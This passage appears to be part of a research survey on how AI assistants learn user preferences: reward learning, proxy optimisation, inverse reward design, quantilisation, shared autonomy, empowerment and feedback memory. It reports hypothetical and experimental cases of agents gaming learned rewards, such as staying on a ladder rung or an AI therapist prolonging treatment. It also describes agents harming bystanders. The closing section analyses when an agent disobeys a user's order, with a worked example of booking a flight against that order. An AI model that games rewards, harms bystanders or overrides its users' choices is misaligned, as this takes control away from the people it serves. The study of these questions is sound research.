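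A common way of learning rewards can produce a much larger error than this. It shows people two short stretches of behaviour and assumes they choose the one with more reward. But people also consider where each stretch ends up, which Marklund and colleagues model by adding the value of the final state. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns the value function instead of the reward function. In the example, it would assign about 0 to the common state, 18.6 to the means and 19.8 to the goal, and the agent would again stay at the means. With longer stretches, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

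Marklund and colleagues cite a case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short exercises, because it would stop earning reward once the patient recovered. Their theorem covers only the three-state world, and they leave the question of how common the problem is to later work.

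A designer can still reward progress safely with potential shaping. In the three-state world, the agent would get 1 point for reaching the means and lose that point when it leaves. Staying there would earn nothing extra, so the full cycle would remain the best policy.

### When the agent optimises hard

In the three-state world, a weak agent that wandered between the states would do less harm than one that found the best policy for its reward function. Two papers study more generally what happens as an agent optimises an imperfect *proxy*, meaning an objective that stands in for the real one.

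Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, assume that a person's utility always increases with each of several attributes of the world, and that these attributes compete for limited resources. The agent optimizes a proxy for this utility that leaves out at least one attribute. It keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the proxy's maximum.

In their example, a website has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The site starts with 2 units each of revenue and quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. An agent that maximises only revenue and quality can first use the spare resources, which raises utility to about 19.5. After that, it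 can increase their total only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and quality and none of the other two, so utility falls to about 14.1, below its starting value.

The general theorem assumes that no gain in one attribute can make up for unlimited losses in another, and that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually reduce the person's utility to any given level, however low.

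In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a more accurate proxy would be safe. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if the person's expected utility approaches its minimum as the agent's power to optimise grows, whatever optimisation method it uses.

| What is wrong with the proxy | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out an attribute (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Limited resources, and an omitted attribute that can fall far enough | Every such proxy eventually does unlimited harm |
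| It may be wrong about a small share of states (Cross and colleagues) | Finitely many states, none of them perfect | A catastrophic proxy exists if even one state can be wrong |
| It is rarely wrong by more than a small amount (Cross and colleagues) | A continuous, bounded world | A catastrophic proxy always exists |
| It includes every attribute but makes different trade-offs (Cross and colleagues) | Attributes with bounded values | Some proxy leads to the worst of the efficient outcomes |

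Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. It agrees exactly with its designers about three of the four settings, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. This agent would pass a test that allows one wrong answer in four. In the continuous case, they add a very narrow spike to the correct utility function at its worst point, so that random tests almost never find it but a powerful optimiser does.

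Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to every proxy that leaves something out, while Cross and colleagues prove only that some proxies that pass a test are harmful. They acknowledge that their narrow spikes are unnatural and that they can't say how likely training is to produce one.

In the flight example, leaving an attribute out does more harm than weighing it wrongly. Suppose the agent finds a coach that costs 40 euros and takes 20 hours, which is worth −640 to a user who values an hour at 30 euros. An agent that ignores duration books the coach, and would book something even slower to save another euro. An agent that values an hour at 10 euros gives the coach −240 and prefers flight A, at −160. If it finds flight C (80 euros, seven and a half hours), it books that instead, but the user loses only 55 euros compared with B. A designer should therefore check that nothing important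 has a weight of zero before refining the weights.

### Treating the specified reward as evidence

The designer wrote the specified reward with certain situations in mind, and it may be a poor guide in others. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and a partly different group of colleagues proposed in 2017, takes this into account:

1. List the reward functions that the designer might have written and the utilities they might have intended.
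2. For each possible reward function, work out how an agent would behave with it in the situations where the designer tested it.
3. Assume that the designer was more likely to write a reward function if that behaviour was better by the intended utility, using the formula for noisy rationality.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to get a probability for each intended utility.

Suppose the designer specified 10 euros an hour, and the alternative was 30. The only test was a choice between a two-hour flight for 60 euros and a flight half an hour shorter for 90. The agent would pick the cheaper flight under either reward function, because the shorter one costs an extra 60 euros per hour saved. The test therefore gave the designer no reason to prefer 10 to 30, and the agent should still treat them as equally likely. If the designer had tested the agent on A and B, it would have picked different flights under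 the two reward functions. With a noise scale of 30, the designer's choice of 10 would then have reduced the probability that the designer intended 30 from 0.5 to 0.27.

With even odds, the agent books flight E (125 euros, four and a half hours), which has a higher expected utility than A or B, even though the specified reward scores it 10 points below A. The designer accepts this apparent loss so that the agent doesn't apply the 10-euro figure to choices where nobody has tested it. The method also needs a record of the tests. It can fail if the list in step 1 is wrong, just as the agent failed when it was wrong about which flights the user saw.

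### Planning cautiously and asking

Once the agent has a probability for each utility, it can limit how bad its choice could be as well as maximise the average. After a user has chosen B over A once, the probability that an hour is worth 30 euros to them is 0.73. Flight B then has the highest expected utility, at −234, and E has −236. But B is 30 euros worse than the best flight if the user values an hour at 10 euros, while E is never more than 10 euros worse than the best. A cautious agent can book E, which is 2 euros worse on average but reduces its largest possible mistake by 20 euros.

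The agent should compare each flight with the best one available to the same user, as in this calculation. If it instead maximised the lowest utility that a flight might have, it would always act as though the user valued an hour at 30 euros, because every journey has a lower utility at that value than at 10 euros. It would do so even when it was nearly sure that the user valued an hour at 10 euros.

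Caution protects the user only against the possibilities on the agent's list. If the user can't bear early departures and no candidate utility mentions departure times, the agent may choose a 5 a.m. flight and regard it as the cautious option. (A missing feature also changes how far the agent should obey the user, which is a separate calculation.)

A question can reveal a possibility that the agent hasn't listed, but it takes the user's time. The agent can work out what an answer is worth, but it uses the same model that may be wrong. In the example with flights F and G, knowing the true value of an hour would be worth about 11 euros to an agent that made the correct inference and is choosing between A and B. The agent that was wrong about what the user saw would value it at only 5 euros. If the user would find a question as annoying as losing 8 euros, this agent won't ask, although it should.

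A designer can reduce this problem by making the agent ask whenever the user does something very unlikely under the agent's model. The mistaken agent gave the choice of F a probability of 9% if an hour was worth 10 euros and less than 2% if it was worth 30. Someone choosing at random would have picked F a third of the time. Before learning anything from the booking, the agent should have asked whether the user had seen A and B. Freedman and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which the robot returns to a safe default when it sees a choice that is impossible under its model.

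The user may also need to correct the objective while the agent works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting a person update the proxy at regular intervals can produce gains where a fixed proxy would eventually cause a loss. On the website, if diversity began to fall, someone could add it to the objective. The agent has to stop or slow down long enough for the person to notice, so it improves the current proxy more slowly than it could.

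### Choosing from ordinary actions

*Quantilisation* limits how hard the agent optimises, and so can reduce the harm from errors that nobody has noticed. Cross and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Taylor, recommend research on it because their results concern agents with unlimited power to optimise. The agent works as follows:

1. Start with a collection of ordinary actions, such as the bookings that human travel agents make for similar trips.
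2. Rank them by estimated utility.
3. Keep the best fraction q, for example the top tenth.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to how common each was in the original collection.

If an agent picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary actions, ranked by estimated utility, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the ordinary ones. Suppose one ordinary booking in a thousand is on a fraudulent website, whose false low prices make it look like the best option. An agent that maximises its estimate will choose the fraudulent booking every time. With q = 0.1, the sampling agent chooses it at most 1% of the time, even though its estimate is completely wrong about that website.

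The loss in score depends on how much the scores of ordinary actions vary. If they are spread evenly between −400 and −160, the top tenth averages −172, so the agent gives up 12 points compared with the apparent optimum. A smaller q reduces this loss and weakens the protection. At q = 1, the agent only imitates the travel agents.

Quantilisation doesn't correct the estimate, so an agent that values an hour at 10 euros will still favour slow flights. It also needs a collection of ordinary actions that are rarely disastrous, which may not exist for a new kind of task. The risk also grows with repeated use. An agent with a 1% chance of choosing the fraudulent website on each trip has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred trips.

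## Assisting without a model of the user's reasoning

A user model can be wrong in ways that more data won't reveal, so some researchers leave it out. Their agents learn from experience which actions turn out well with a particular user, try to give the user more control, or change their behaviour when the user complains. None of these agents has to explain the user's choices. They still depend on assumptions about the user, which are easier to overlook because they aren't written down as a model.

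### Learning shared control from reward

In *shared autonomy*, a person and an agent control the same machine together. Earlier systems inferred the person's goal from their input and then helped them reach it. This required knowing how the machine responds to its controls, which goals the person might have, and how a person with each goal would behave. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a system that can work without any of this knowledge.

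Their agent treats the user's input as one more sensor reading. At each moment, it receives the state of the machine together with the control the user has just pressed, and a neural network estimates the value of every possible action given both. The network learns from a reward with two parts:

R = R_general + R_feedback

The designer writes R_general, which might penalise tilting or moving too fast. R_feedback is a signal that depends on what the user wanted, such as a button press at the end of an attempt to say whether it succeeded. If pressing "left" usually comes before a successful landing on the left, the network learns that steering left is worth more when the user presses "left". It doesn't need to list the possible landing sites or give them probabilities.

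An agent that always took the highest-valued action would often ignore what the user pressed. People steer by watching how a machine responds and adjusting, so their input gets worse if the machine keeps ignoring it. Reddy and colleagues therefore let the agent depart from its apparent optimum, using this rule:

1. Subtract the value of the worst action from the value of every action, so that the worst one scores 0.
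2. Keep the actions that score at least (1 − α) times as much as the best one.
3. Of these, take the action most similar to what the user did.

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the agent's *tolerance*. Suppose four actions have values of 10, 9, 6 and 0. With α = 0.2, an action must score at least 8, so the agent keeps the first two. With α = 0.5, the threshold falls to 5 and the agent keeps the first three. If the user chose the action worth 6, the agent would carry it out at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.2 it would take whichever of the first two was more similar to the user's choice. At α = 0 it always takes the best action, and at α = 1 it always carries out the user's action.

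The subtraction in step 1 is necessary because values can be negative. If the four actions were worth −10, −11, −14 and −20, then 0.8 times the best value would be −8, which none of the actions reaches. Subtracting the lowest value, −20, from each gives 10, 9, 6 and 0 again.

Multiplying all the values by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the rule's result, which is convenient when a learned reward has no natural unit. However, the agent's tolerance also depends on how bad the worst option is. Suppose the flight agent thinks an hour is worth 10 euros to the user, and the user orders flight B. If the only flights are A (−160), E (−170) and B (−190), then B, as the worst option, scores 0 and the agent refuses to book it at any α below 1. If the list also includes the 20-hour coach (−240), the scores are 80 for A, 70 for E and 50 for B, and the agent books B at any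 α of 0.375 or more. In both cases, the agent estimates that B is worth 30 euros less to the user than A. A designer who knows the unit can avoid this problem by setting the tolerance in euros.

Reddy and colleagues tested the system on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. The agent, which they call the copilot, cannot see the flags. They began with simulated pilots. The "laggy" pilot repeats its previous action 85% of the time and otherwise takes the right one. The "noisy" pilot sometimes takes a wrong action, and the "sensor" pilot fires the side thrusters towards the flags but never uses the main engine.

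| Pilot | Landed, alone | Landed, with copilot | Crashed, alone | Crashed, with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| None (copilot flies alone) | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |

The copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at helping the pilot land. With its help, the laggy pilot crashed 56 percentage points less often but landed only 14 points more often. More than half of the assisted attempts ended in neither a crash nor a landing at the site. For comparison, a pilot trained to play well with full information landed 72% of the time.

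The best tolerance α depended on the pilot. It was about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy pilots, whose actions were often right, and 0 for the sensor pilot, whose actions showed where the flags were but would have crashed the spacecraft. (A copilot with α = 0 still uses the pilot's input, because the input affects the value of each action.) The copilots also became specialised to the pilot they trained with. In a separate test with the sensor pilot, the copilot trained with that pilot landed 46% of the time, while those trained with another pilot or none landed at most 10% of the time. The network had apparently learned a small user model, including what this pilot's "left" meant, in a form that nobody can inspect.

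In another experiment, the copilot received a list of the possible landing sites and a model of a competent pilot, and it inferred the site using Bayes' rule. This worked better for the laggy pilot than learning from its raw input, because the laggy pilot behaves enough like a competent one. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a designer who has an approximately correct user model should use it.

They then tested the copilot with 12 people, strengthening the spacecraft's legs because the standard game was too hard and setting α to 0.6 while the player was pressing a key and 0 otherwise. Each person played 30 rounds with the copilot and 30 without, and every player landed more often and crashed less often with it. Player and copilot together also landed more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often than it did. Players found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and felt that it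 steadied the spacecraft too much, which slowed the descent.

Finally, four people flew a real quadrotor drone and tried to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film. People tended to turn the camera first and then leave the flying to the copilot, and they succeeded far more often than alone. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence "mainly anecdotal" because so few people took part. The experiment also doesn't test intermediate tolerances, because α was 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the person and the copilot took turns at the controls. In both studies, the game or the experimenter decided whether an attempt had succeeded, so neither tested whether users could judge this reliably.

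### Giving the user more options

An agent can also help without learning what the user wants. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot that moves them makes it easier for a person to reach any of the rooms beyond. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turn this idea into an objective based on *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

E(s) = the maximum of I(A; S_T | s)

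Here A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state of the world after them, and I is *mutual information*, the amount that learning A would reduce our uncertainty about S_T. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

If each action always has the same outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. A traveller using a website with four buttons, each of which books a different flight, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons book the same flight, the traveller can reach only three outcomes, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the website ignores the buttons and books a flight at random, the traveller has 0 bits, although they could still end up on any of the four flights.

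The agent then maximises

R_original + c × (the user's empowerment),

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

Du and colleagues first compared this with goal inference in a small grid. A simulated person stood in the centre with a heavy block on each side, and only the agent could move the blocks. The table gives the results of 100 trials for each method, with the average number of steps in successful trials.

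| What the agent did | Person reached the goal | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the agent pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the agent no further evidence that it had made a mistake. The empowerment agent had no list of goals to get wrong, but the person needed nearly twice as many steps with it as with an agent that inferred the goal from a short, correct list.

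Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for a game with a human player. For Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues simulated ten random sequences of actions from each state and used the spread of the spacecraft's final positions as a rough substitute. They added this measure to the reward of a copilot based on the one from 2018. With the noisy simulated pilot, the landing rate rose from 8.5% to 30.7%. With the laggy pilot, the two copilots did about equally well, at 38.4% without the new term and 37.3% with it.

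Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed 17% of the time with the original reward and 33% with the empowerment term. The empowerment copilot had learned, without being programmed to, to steady the spacecraft, which made it easier to steer. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of questions. The only difference that remained significant was that players found parts of the task easier with the empowerment copilot.

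This study set the weight c to only 0.001. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The flight agent would have a similar problem. A user who can book A, B or E has 1.58 bits of empowerment over which flight they take, and booking one reduces this to zero. An agent that maximised only empowerment would never complete a booking. It needs another way to learn that the user is ready to give up the remaining options.

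### Measuring the influence the user actually has

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. They use *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions the person actually takes instead of the most influence they could have. Their agent receives a reward of

log [P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)].

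The reward is large when knowing what the person did makes it much easier to predict what happens later. Suppose users who press "book B" travel on B 90% of the time, and someone who hadn't seen which button they pressed would have expected B only half the time. When a user presses "book B" and then travels on B, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the agent picked a flight without looking at the button, the two probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

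The method estimates this ratio with *successor representations*, which summarise the states likely to follow the present one. Two neural networks produce these summaries, only one of which takes the person's action as an input. Both learn to distinguish the states that followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. The difference between their outputs gives the reward, and the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over time.

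In the grid with two blocks, this agent and that of Du and colleagues ended up about equally good. With five or more blocks, the new agent did better and the older one did worse than an agent that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested Overcooked, a cooking game in which the agent passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
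|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

In these tests, which involved no real people, the agent that inferred the cook's reward scored within about a point of a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the cramped room. The table therefore shows that effective empowerment can do better than a failed inference, but gives little evidence of how it would compare with a successful one.

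In one example from the coordination ring, the agent waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It did this because adding the onion increased the effect of the cook's action, but filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner.

Effective empowerment also depends on how varied the user's behaviour is. If every booking goes through, a user who picks A and B equally often from the same page has an effective empowerment of 1 bit. One who picks B 73% of the time has 0.84 bits, and one who always picks B has 0 bits, despite getting the flight they want every time. An agent that maximises this measure is therefore rewarded for keeping users undecided.

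Myers and colleagues do prove a link between effective empowerment and what the user values. If the agent looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward to the user),

where e is about 2.718. A high effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain minimum of average reward. But β here is the same number that describes noisy rationality, so the proof assumes that the user chooses in this way. It also assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world, and that the person and agent could reach every state. These assumptions amount to a user model, and not a very realistic one for travellers, who rarely want to spend the night in an airport.

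The theorem also averages over all the goals the user might have, so it guarantees nothing about a particular user's goal. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment may conflict with a goal that limits a person's other options. For example, a family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children for this reason.

### Effects on other people

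Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) describes a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. A flight agent could similarly leave other travelers with fewer seats by holding refundable ones on A, B and E until its user decided between them.

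They measure the harm to a bystander as the bystander's effective empowerment when the assistant acts at random, minus the bystander's effective empowerment with the trained assistant. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if this difference is positive. They ran simulations on a grid of 25 squares with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

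| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objection therefore applies to goal inference at least as much as to empowerment. The difference between the two methods was significant in the last two rows, and largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three turns. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and removed that interference. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's options, so it gained less by freezing the bystander.

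These percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left them there because freeing them would not have helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the trained assistant's inaction counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant.

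Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment as a remedy. They tested this on 106 layouts in which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the others. It also reduced the user's reward. The equal weights were arbitrary, and the assistant would need to know what every bystander could do, which would be difficult in a shared office. A designer could instead forbid particular harms, such as holding more than one seat per traveller, without measuring anyone's empowerment.

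### Remembering corrections

A pilot corrects a machine many times a minute. The user of a language-model agent does so less often but in words, which the agent can store and use again. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, propose an agent that keeps short notes about each user and follows three steps for every task:

1. It looks up the relevant notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question and stores the answer.
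2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user says that the result was wrong, it rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

Questions and corrections deal with different mistakes. An agent that knows nothing about a user's taste in drinks can tell that it needs to ask. But if it has a note that the user likes Coke, it sees no reason to ask, so when the user switches to Sprite, it will keep bringing Coke until the user objects.

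Liang and colleagues express this as a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose there are T tasks, a share γ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. The agent asks k questions about each ambiguous task, and each question has m possible answers. Then

expected mistakes ≤ K + γT/mᵏ.

With 100 tasks, 30 of them ambiguous, three changes of preference and one question with four possible answers about each ambiguous task, the limit is 3 + 30/4 = 10.5 mistakes. A second such question about each ambiguous task would reduce it to 4.9. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T after a single change, because the agent gets no signal that its notes are out of date.

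The proof assumes that users answer truthfully, that every answer cuts the probability of a wrong action by at least a factor of m, and that a single correction reveals the right action. The first assumption excludes a user who misreads a timetable and then corrects the agent for a mistake it didn't make. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not handle confused or inconsistent feedback.

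They tested the agent with 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 of a shopping assistant. A language model played each user, except that a fixed set of rules judged the purchases. The household preferences depended on the situation: one user wanted black coffee in general but herbal tea when drowsy. The agent first learned from the users and then took a test with no feedback. The experimenters then changed the users' preferences, let the agent learn again, and gave it a second test. These are the success rates in the two tests:

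| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than the agent with no memory. It had become confident in its notes, so it rarely asked anything and acted on preferences the users no longer had. Corrections produced most of the improvement in all four tests, and adding questions gained another 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Questions were more useful during learning, when they prevented many of the early mistakes that users would otherwise have had to correct.

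Both sets of tasks test whether the agent chose an acceptable item, so they don't show whether it has learned how much a preference matters. Suppose a user complains about the six hours that flight A takes, and the agent writes down "prefers shorter flights". This note supports choosing B over A, but it would equally support choosing a three-hour flight for 500 euros. To use the note sensibly, the agent has to know roughly how much an hour is worth to the user, the quantity it was trying to do without. A better note would record the prices and durations of the flights the user had compared.

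### Learning from the user's next message

Users don't always say what was wrong. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses a much weaker signal, the tone of the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" give a reward of −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" give up to +1. The reward has less weight if the user has changed the subject.

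Their system, VARS, also stores preferences as notes, such as "when coding, include type hints", and uses the rewards to learn which notes to bring up for each user. It represents each note as a *vector*, a list of 256 numbers, and each user as two vectors in the same space. One user vector lasts from session to session, and the other resets to zero each session. When a request comes in, VARS ranks the notes by their relevance to the request plus a bonus for how well they match the user's vectors. It gives the top notes to the language model, which itself never changes. The user's vectors then move towards the notes used if the user reacts well, and away from them if the user reacts badly.

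A user may be annoyed for reasons unrelated to the notes, such as a mistake in the mathematics, so the system counts only part of each reaction. If it had found a note closely related to the request and the user still complained strongly, the notes were probably not the cause, and it gives the complaint a weight of 0.2. If it had found nothing related, the weight is 0.9. Suppose a user's reactions have averaged 0.2 and the user now writes "redo", which scores −1. The update is proportional to 0.2 × (−1 − 0.2) = −0.24 in the first case and to 0.9 × (−1 − 0.2) = −1.08 in the second. When Hao and colleagues removed these weights, the vectors grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

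VARS was tested on mathematics and programming tasks with 60 simulated users, who had 43 preferences each on average and took part in 60 sessions. A session timed out if the user and agent had not finished after ten turns. "User tokens" measures how much the user had to write, where a token is a word or part of one.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Timed out | User tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
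| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Writes a summary after each session and rereads it | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Rereads the full history | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Looks up notes without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| Rereads every note | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

VARS did not complete significantly more tasks than the agent that wrote summaries, and the agent with no memory did almost as well as either. But VARS saved users effort. It had fewer timeouts than the summary-writing agent (p = 0.046), and its users wrote less (p = 0.021). Both p-values are from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests would double them, and the difference in timeouts would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

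The agent that looked up notes without user vectors needed the fewest words from its users but timed out in 44% of sessions, so a designer should not assume that a quiet user is being helped well. VARS runs some risk of this mistake because it treats a user who carries on without complaining as more satisfied. A user may stop complaining because they are tired of repeating a preference, or thank the agent for broken code they haven't run yet. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have the same problem. The test could not measure how often real users behave in these ways, because a language model played every user.

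### The assumptions that remain

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's aims from their errors, also applies to these methods. An agent without a user model still needs a criterion for success, which the designer supplies by trusting a success button, deciding that more options are better, or treating a complaint as proof of a mistake.

The tolerance α is a hidden assumption of this kind. Reddy and colleagues set it to 0.6 to suit the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player, so it plays a similar role to β in noisy rationality. If α is too high, the agent lets a poor pilot crash, and if it is too low, the agent keeps correcting a good one. But β affects what the agent learns from each choice, whereas α only determines which choices it carries out. The agent can't learn from α whether the user had a good reason for a particular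 choice.

These agents don't account for a user's false beliefs. Suppose a user values an hour at 12 euros and wrongly believes that flight A takes nine hours instead of six. Flight A is really worth −172 to this user and flight B −196, but the user thinks A is worth −208 and therefore orders B.

- A shared-control agent with enough tolerance books B. The flight arrives on time, the user reports a success, and the agent learns to book B when this user asks for it.
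- An empowerment agent makes sure that the user can book either flight, and the user books B.
- An agent that learns from corrections or replies gets no complaint, because the user is satisfied with B. If it had booked A instead, the user might have objected before the journey, and the agent would have stored the objection as a preference.

In each case, the user loses 24 euros, and the feedback doesn't reveal the loss because it depends on the same false belief as the order. To see that telling the user how long A takes was worthwhile, the agent would have to consider that the user might be wrong about it, which is the beginning of a user model. A designer who doesn't want to build one can have the agent always state the price and duration of the best alternative before it books.

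The two approaches can also be used together. Du and colleagues point out that after their goal-inferring agent blocked the goal, it could have recovered by switching to empowerment, which would have led it to move the block away. A flight agent could estimate the value of an hour from bookings and use corrections to detect when that estimate is out of date. The table compares the methods when each is used alone.

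| Method | What it assumes about the user | Data it needs | Can it tell a mistake from a preference? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With a user model** | | | | |
| Inference with noisy rationality | Better options are more likely choices, and errors have no consistent direction | Choices, and the options the user saw | Only occasional slips | Learns a consistent mistake as a preference |
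| Inference with beliefs and biases | The designer has included the right kinds of error | Choices in varied situations, or reactions to advice | Yes, for the errors in the model | Becomes confident in a wrong explanation if the real error is missing |
| Networks trained with a simulated user | The simulated user behaves like the real one | Many simulated tasks, and ideally recordings of people | Only mistakes that the simulated user also makes | Misreads people who behave differently |
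| **Without a user model** | | | | |
| Shared control learned from reward | The user's input has a steady relation to the goal, and someone can recognise success | Many attempts, with a reward for each | Only if the mistake lowers the reward | Works badly for a new kind of user, and repeats errors that nobody notices |
| Empowerment | More options are better, and the user can choose well among them | The user's actions and their effects | No | Keeps options open when the user wants to commit, and may take them from other people |
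| Remembered corrections | The user notices errors and describes them truthfully | Answers and corrections over many tasks | No | Stores mistaken corrections, and misses how much a preference matters |
| Rewards from the user's replies | Thanks and complaints reflect how good the help was | Ordinary conversation | No | Takes politeness or resignation for satisfaction |

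## Deciding when to follow a choice that looks wrong

However an agent learns what its user wants, the user will sometimes order an option that doesn't look best. The agent can then carry out the order, choose the option it ranks highest instead, or ask. Suppose the flight agent has twice seen its user choose flight B (160 euros, 3 hours) over flight A (100 euros, 6 hours). It believes with probability 0.88 that an hour is worth 30 euros to this user, and with probability 0.12 that it is worth 10. The user now orders A.

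The order is itself evidence. With a noise scale of 30 euros, a user who values an hour at 30 euros orders A 27% of the time, and one who values it at 10 euros orders A 73% of the time. The probability of 30 euros therefore falls to

0.88 × 0.27 / (0.88 × 0.27 + 0.12 × 0.73) = 0.73.

On average, B is still better than A by 0.73 × 30 − 0.27 × 30, or about 14 euros. If the agent trusts this calculation, it should book B against the user's order.

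### Obedience and what it costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this decision in an assistance game with many rounds. In each round, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different one. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and the robot has to learn the weights from the orders, some of which may be mistakes. The robot's action does not affect later rounds, so the robot has no reason to experiment.

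They define two quantities:

obedience = the probability that the robot does what the human ordered

autonomy advantage = the expected value of (reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action)

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to gain an advantage. The best robot averages the possible weights, given every order so far, including the latest, and takes the action that scores highest by that average. If its model of the human is correct, its autonomy advantage is never negative, because it disobeys only when it expects to do better.

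Suppose an agent initially thinks a user is equally likely to value an hour at 10 or 30 euros. The user actually values it at 30 and chooses between flights A and B on every trip. The agent follows the first order because it has no other evidence. If the second order contradicts the first, the two cancel out and the agent has no reason to disobey. It can first disobey on the third trip, if the user orders one flight twice and then the other, which happens about 20% of the time. The agent sometimes misjudges which order was the mistake, but it is right more often than wrong, so the user gains 2.7 euros on average on that trip.

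After many trips, the agent is almost certain that this user is better off with B, so it always books B. Its obedience is then 73%, the share of orders that were right, and its autonomy advantage is 0.27 × 30, or about 8 euros a trip. With a more erratic user, whose noise scale is 60 euros, obedience would settle at 62% and the advantage at about 11 euros. The agent would take longer to reach those values because it would learn less from each order. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

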